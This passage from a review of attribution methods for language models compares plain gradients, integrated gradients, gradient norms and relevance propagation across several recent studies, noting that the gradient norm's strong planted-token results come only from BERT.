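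Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines mistakes by language models, plain gradients gave the highest scores to largely irrelevant words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP favored words that stated the task's constraints, such as "not allowed" and "commas". *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested, but did not test relevance propagation.

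Integrated gradients can also find the obvious class-indicative words but miss subtler ones. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that, on a collection of hate speech, masking the words this method ranked highest lowered accuracy sharply because they were explicit terms of abuse. But the method often overlooked words that were hateful only in context.

None of these recent comparisons repeats the planted-token test of Bastings and colleagues on a current language model, so the gradient norm's near-perfect results come only from BERT. The weak results for "plain gradients" don't show whether the norm would do as well on current models. Scores do better on a deletion test if they distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and the norm can't do this because it is never negative.
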